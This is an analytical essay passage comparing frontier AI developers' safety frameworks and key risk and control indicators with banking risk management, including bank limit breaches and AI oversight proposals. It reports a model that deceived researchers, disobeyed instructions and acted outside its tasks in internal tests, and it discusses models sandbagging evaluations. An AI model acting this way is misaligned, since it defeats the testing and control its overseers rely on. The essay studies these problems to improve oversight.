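| OpenAI | For AI that improves AI: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No stated level of security that counts as enough; general aims for preventing misuse, such as resisting jailbreaks |
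| Google DeepMind | For AI that speeds up AI research: progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A security level from RAND's scale, with reasons for the choice |
| G42 | Four levels of capability | At one level, theft of the model must be "highly unlikely"; detailed measures against misuse for levels 1 to 3 but not level 4 |

In these examples, OpenAI gives a number for the risk and Google DeepMind uses a recognised scale for the control, but neither does both in the same pair. Google DeepMind's threshold also became vaguer when the newer version of its framework dropped an example of substantial acceleration, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate.

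Some policies also let the required safeguards depend on competitors. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it might lower its requirements if another developer had equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar provisions. Such clauses are hard to reconcile with SaferAI's rule, in which the tolerance is an absolute limit.

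Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes KRIs and KCIs. They suggest that companies could borrow good governance from banks and other industries, but that the methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. The problems with the cyber models fit that explanation, but a lack of methods doesn't excuse every shortcoming, since a company can define "meaningful uplift" without a Monte Carlo simulation.

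The scores warrant some caution. SaferAI graded companies against its own framework, which none of them had promised to follow. It also disclosed that it had helped write the policy of G42, which came third with 24%. The choice of criteria affects the ranking too. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another assessor, AI Lab Watch, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

The study also assessed companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with careful internal practices but a brief policy would score badly, while one that broke detailed promises could score well. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. The finding that numerical thresholds were rare is more reliable than the overall percentages because anyone can check it against the text of the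 policies.

### Policies and decisions in 2026

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy resembled SaferAI's rule in form. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required for each. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Stelling and colleagues graded a later version of the policy.

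Anthropic (2026) dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in Version 3.0, released on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses, and quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

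Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review of those reports. It is arguably closer than the old policy to banking practice, where a breach leads to a report and managers decide what to do. But it is further from SaferAI's rule, because the company no longer commits to stopping when its safeguards fall short.

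OpenAI provides the nearest recent example of a KRI–KCI rule in operation. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The designation required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, and the company released the model, GPT-6 Astra, that month.

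So a capability crossed a line that the company had drawn in advance, and stronger controls followed. But the line is described in words, and OpenAI's staff had to judge whether the evidence met it. The policy was also changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had come close to the threshold. Bankers want a written procedure for changing thresholds in situations like this. Constantin also reported new monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead, which is some evidence that OpenAI was adding controls.

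OpenAI has since turned to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of the company's process, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

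A safety case can include KRIs and KCIs as evidence, but reviewers have to judge whether the whole argument is convincing, whereas paired KRI and KCI thresholds set in advance what a given result requires. One detail in the November document looks like a KCI: a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. To pair this with a KRI threshold, OpenAI would have to specify the level of risk at which 35 seconds is fast enough.

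The clearest case of a company holding back a model came after all the policies Stelling and colleagues graded. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, so the decision had a commercial cost.

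In SaferAI's terms, these tests come closest to an assurance KCI, which is evidence that a capable model will not cause harm. OpenAI did not get that evidence and withheld the model, much as SaferAI's rule would require. Under a full KRI–KCI rule, OpenAI would also have stated in advance how often a model may deceive its testers on a fixed set of tasks, and which extra safeguards, if any, would permit a release above that rate. Outsiders can infer from OpenAI's statement that it applied a release standard this time, but they cannot tell what the standard is or check that the next model has to meet the same one.

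## How well does the banking model transfer to frontier AI?

Banks have used risk indicators for much longer than AI companies have, so their results are the natural first test of the model. Those results are weaker than the official guidance might suggest.

### The record in banking

The Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014) surveyed 60 systemically important banks in 20 jurisdictions, which answered 180 questions about their own practices. Nobody visited the banks to check the answers, so the results probably overstate the quality of their practices. Even so, key risk and performance indicators received the lowest ratings of all the tools for managing operational risk. More than half of the banks had not fully introduced them across their business lines, and only half had a complete process for tracking exceptions to their thresholds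 and limits. Many also struggled to combine indicators from different divisions.

A few banks had no such indicators because they did not use the advanced measurement approach to capital and so were not required to have them. They evidently saw indicators as an input to a capital calculation and had not considered using them to manage risk. The review measured how fully banks had adopted indicators, but not whether banks with better indicators lost less money.

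The advanced approach did not last. In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed replacing it with a standard formula based on a bank's financial statements and past losses. The Committee called the advanced approach's modelling "unduly complex" and found that it had left some banks with too little capital. It added that banks modelled their risks in such different ways that nobody could compare the results, which eroded confidence in capital ratios.

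This history is a problem for SaferAI's pairing rule, under which a firm would also estimate its own risk and derive its obligations from the estimate. Banks did this with years of loss records and a supervisor's approval, and the Basel Committee still abandoned the approach. Its decision is an argument against letting a firm's own model determine how much protection the firm needs, but not against measuring risk, since the Committee kept indicators as a tool for day-to-day management.

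### Two banks that breached their limits

The next two cases concern limits on market and interest-rate risk, not operational KRIs, but the mechanism is similar. A bank tracks a number, and somebody is supposed to respond when it crosses a set threshold.

In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's excess deposits, made bets on credit derivatives that became known as the "London Whale" trades. Their portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months and lost at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio breached the limits or advisory levels on all five of the office's risk measures in those three months. There were more than 330 breaches between January and April, and by mid-April one measure was more than eleven times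 its limit.

The bank's reporting worked. Managers routinely received notice of the breaches, and a January notice reached the chief executive, but they mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. In February another risk model estimated a possible loss of $6.3 billion a year, very close to the eventual loss, and staff in the office dismissed it as "garbage".

In late January, while it was over the limit, the office also adopted a new model for calculating value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period. The new model halved the estimate, which ended the breach and let the traders take on more risk. In May the bank withdrew the model after finding calculation errors. The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had received the breach reports on time, but the Subcommittee found no evidence that its staff had analysed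 them or asked about the trades.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. It had invested their money largely in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank addressed a breach by changing its assumptions about deposits, and over the same period it removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

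Supervisors had seen the warning, and an internal Federal Reserve report for the last quarter of 2021 noted that the bank was over its limits. They still rated its management of interest-rate risk satisfactory, and the bank failed before they completed a planned downgrade. They had also relied on a poor indicator of stable funding, the ratio of core deposits to total assets. The bank looked comparatively safe on this measure, although its deposits were concentrated in large, uninsured accounts whose owners could withdraw their money quickly.

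These cases show that a bank can measure a risk, report the breach and still do nothing. They do not show how often limits work, because cases where a trader cuts a position in time do not lead to Senate reports. In both banks, it was easier to change the model than to reduce the exposure. SaferAI's halt rule would make it harder for managers to ignore a breach, but it would not help much if the same managers could rewrite the risk model.

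### The case for borrowing from finance

Malcolm Murray, a co-author of SaferAI's framework, argues in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that finance is a useful model because its risks are varied and change quickly. A financial firm can lose millions in seconds, and a new AI model can make earlier risk estimates obsolete within months. Murray therefore thinks that industries with slower-moving technology, such as nuclear power, are likely the wrong place to look for techniques.

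Financial institutions deal with this by giving each type of risk a single owner, who must stay aware of new threats. The owners meet regularly as a committee, which can act quickly and notice where their risks overlap. Murray wrote that AI companies did not normally do this, and proposed owners for areas such as malware, national security and discrimination.

Murray draws lessons about adversaries from cybersecurity, about handling many kinds of risk from enterprise risk management, and about harm to outsiders from environmental regulation. The argument from finance is thus mainly about organisation, and it is persuasive on that point because named owners and a committee require few resources. It does not show that banks' calibration methods would work for AI. JPMorgan's case also suggests that an owner needs the authority to stop a business from taking more risk. The investment office had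 its own risk staff, and some of them joined the traders in attacking the risk measures.

### Losses and who bears them

Banks can compare their indicators with actual losses, but AI developers have no record of catastrophes to learn from. The usual reply, that banks also lack data on extreme losses, is largely right. Under the advanced approach, banks had to estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss from as little as five years of their own records. The chance that five years include such a loss is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Even if 60 banks each pooled five years of records and their losses were independent, the chance would be only about 26%.

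The Basel Committee's review describes banks using expert scenarios to assess rare, severe events that their other tools might miss. SaferAI's researchers similarly asked experts about cyberattacks. But banks also have many small losses, which let them test at least the part of a model that covers everyday losses. AI-assisted fraud and hacking could provide similar data. A biological attack might come without any smaller losses beforehand, which would leave a developer unable to check its estimates before the attack.

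Banks and AI developers also differ in who bears the losses when things go wrong. A bank's board can reasonably set an appetite for risk because the bank's shareholders are the first to lose money. If a terrorist used an AI model to develop a bioweapon, society would bear the harm. A developer that sets its own tolerance is deciding how much danger other people should accept, which is why SaferAI would prefer regulators to set that tolerance.

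Banking offers some support for SaferAI's position. Bank failures hurt outsiders too, and the Federal Reserve justifies supervision on the grounds that the aims of boards and managers are "not perfectly aligned with those of the public". Public authorities therefore set minimum capital requirements regardless of a bank's own risk appetite. An AI regulator could similarly set a maximum risk tolerance and let developers choose a stricter one.

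Capital is harder to replace, because it covers even losses that the bank underestimated. In the invented hacking example above, one wrong estimate left expected damage at $90 million a year when the tolerance was $50 million. A bank that underestimated its losses by $40 million could pay the difference out of capital, but the developer's extra $40 million in damage would fall on the companies that criminals hacked.

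Insurance or legal liability could compensate some of those companies, and a developer could hold money for that purpose. But none of these would undo deaths or restore control over an escaped model. AI safeguards have nothing comparable to a bank's capital behind them, so they need wider safety margins than a bank's controls.

### Risks that companies share

Bank supervisors also worry about risks that build up across many banks. One bank can safely sell an asset in a hurry, but if every bank sells the same asset at once, the price collapses. SaferAI's framework deals with one developer at a time. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a sector-wide system modelled on Basel III, the capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The proposal covers models that AI companies use internally, which often run before any public release and face less regulation.

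Its first part is a reporting channel. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to specialist teams with response plans ready. The clearinghouse would also look for patterns that no single company could see. For instance, if the same jailbreak worked on two companies' models, the cause might be a shared design, training dataset or software tool.

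The second part consists of safety "buffers": restrictions and checks that become stricter as three metrics worsen. The first metric, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy compared with the most autonomous system in the sector, and R is its reach compared with the most widely deployed one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The second metric, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, measures how thoroughly people have tested the model:

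CRTH = Σ (hours × independence × access)

where the sum runs over the testers. The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure or in unfamiliar situations. A model with high ECAR, few weighted testing hours or a low robustness score would face requirements such as network isolation, slower deployment and more independent audits.

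The weights in these formulas are not calibrated, and small changes to them can alter which model scores higher. Mehta suggests an access weight of 1.0 for testers who can inspect a model's internals, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune it and 0.2 for those who can only send it requests, but calls these values placeholders. Suppose fully independent testers spend 1,000 hours sending requests to one model and 300 hours fine-tuning another. The first model scores 200 and the second scores 210. Raising the lowest weight from 0.2 to 0.25 increases the first model's score to 250, which puts it ahead.

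Another difficulty is that a model's ECAR can fall when a different model gains users, because reach (R) is measured relative to the most widely deployed model. If a model has 10 million users and the leading model has 20 million, R is 0.5. If the leading model grows to 100 million users, the first model's R falls to 0.1 and its ECAR drops by 80%, although it is no less dangerous than before. Mehta regards this re-anchoring as appropriate for a measure of the whole sector, but it could loosen one company's safeguards because another company had grown.

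Buffers would also tighten when capabilities across the sector were rising quickly and relax when progress slowed, as Basel III lets regulators demand more capital during a credit boom. Mehta acknowledges that accountants cannot audit a model's capability as they audit a balance sheet, that no market continuously reprices an AI company's risk, and that no central bank can step in after a failure. Precise-looking ratios could therefore give false assurance. Mehta proposes testing the metrics in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them. Until then, the reporting channel is the more convincing half of the proposal, because it could be useful even if nobody agreed on the weights.

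### Supervisors with the power to act

Bank examiners can inspect a bank's records, issue formal findings and begin enforcement action. AI companies now face some outside oversight, but most of it does not go this far.

The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Those that sign it define their own criteria for acceptable risk and report to the EU's AI Office. The Act's legal powers, which include fines, back the Code. Mehta notes that tools a company builds only for its own use remain largely outside these rules.

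California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties for violations. However, developers choose their own thresholds, and the law does not place examiners inside their companies.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies may hire auditors before there is a common standard to audit against.

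Outside reviewers with good access can still lack the power to demand changes. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did not want confidential information to help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Bank examiners' reports are often confidential too, but examiners can demand changes based on what they find.

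Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. This resembles having bank examiners on site, except that Anthropic invites the evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement.

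Legal powers don't guarantee effective supervision. The supervisors of both JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank had plenty of them. The Federal Reserve spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to fix Silicon Valley Bank's management problems, and the bank failed before receiving it. An AI company might train and release a new model in that time. This is a good reason to agree on some responses in advance, as SaferAI proposes, and to let supervisors enforce them without building a new case each time.

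### Gaming the indicators

Both banks improved a number without reducing the risk behind it. In response to this sort of behaviour, the latest Basel rules prevent a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets, the total used to calculate required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for AI, with companies publishing both their own score and the standard one. SaferAI's rule could similarly set a minimum level of safeguards for each test score, and a developer's own risk model could raise that minimum but not lower it.

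The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also recommended investigating any new risk model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. The equivalent for AI would be an outside review whenever a company changes a test and its AI model then appears less dangerous.

An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested, a complication that banks do not face. A count of overdue patches, for example, changes only if people install patches or alter the records. Mehta cites experiments from 2024 in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hides a capability makes the KRI too low, and one that behaves better in tests than in use makes the KCI too high. Both errors, which can occur together, lead a developer to think that its safeguards are sufficient when they are not.

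An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how hard it is to choose even one shared indicator. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If L is the model's average loss per token (a word or part of a word), then

perplexity = exp(L), where L is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token).

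A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to require evidence of adequate safeguards before anyone passes a limit. Their proposal has the same structure as SaferAI's pairs, with perplexity as the KRI and the ability to monitor models as a likely KCI. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to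 a company that broke the rules.

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which are listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the reply. First, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Second, developers can change the loss by altering the training setup or the evaluation format. Third, a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

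Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, which compare loss with a broader index of capability, support the first point:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable on this index. This is a serious defect in a KRI, because the rule would have triggered stronger safeguards for the less capable model.

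Perplexity may still be useful alongside other measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of them, and Kaplan wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures. According to oaoage, Anthropic favours combining indicators of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, which would be harder for a company to manipulate all at once. For now, each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their levels. A common limit on loss would first need a common test, much as the Basel Committee had to replace banks' own models with a single formula before it could compare their results.
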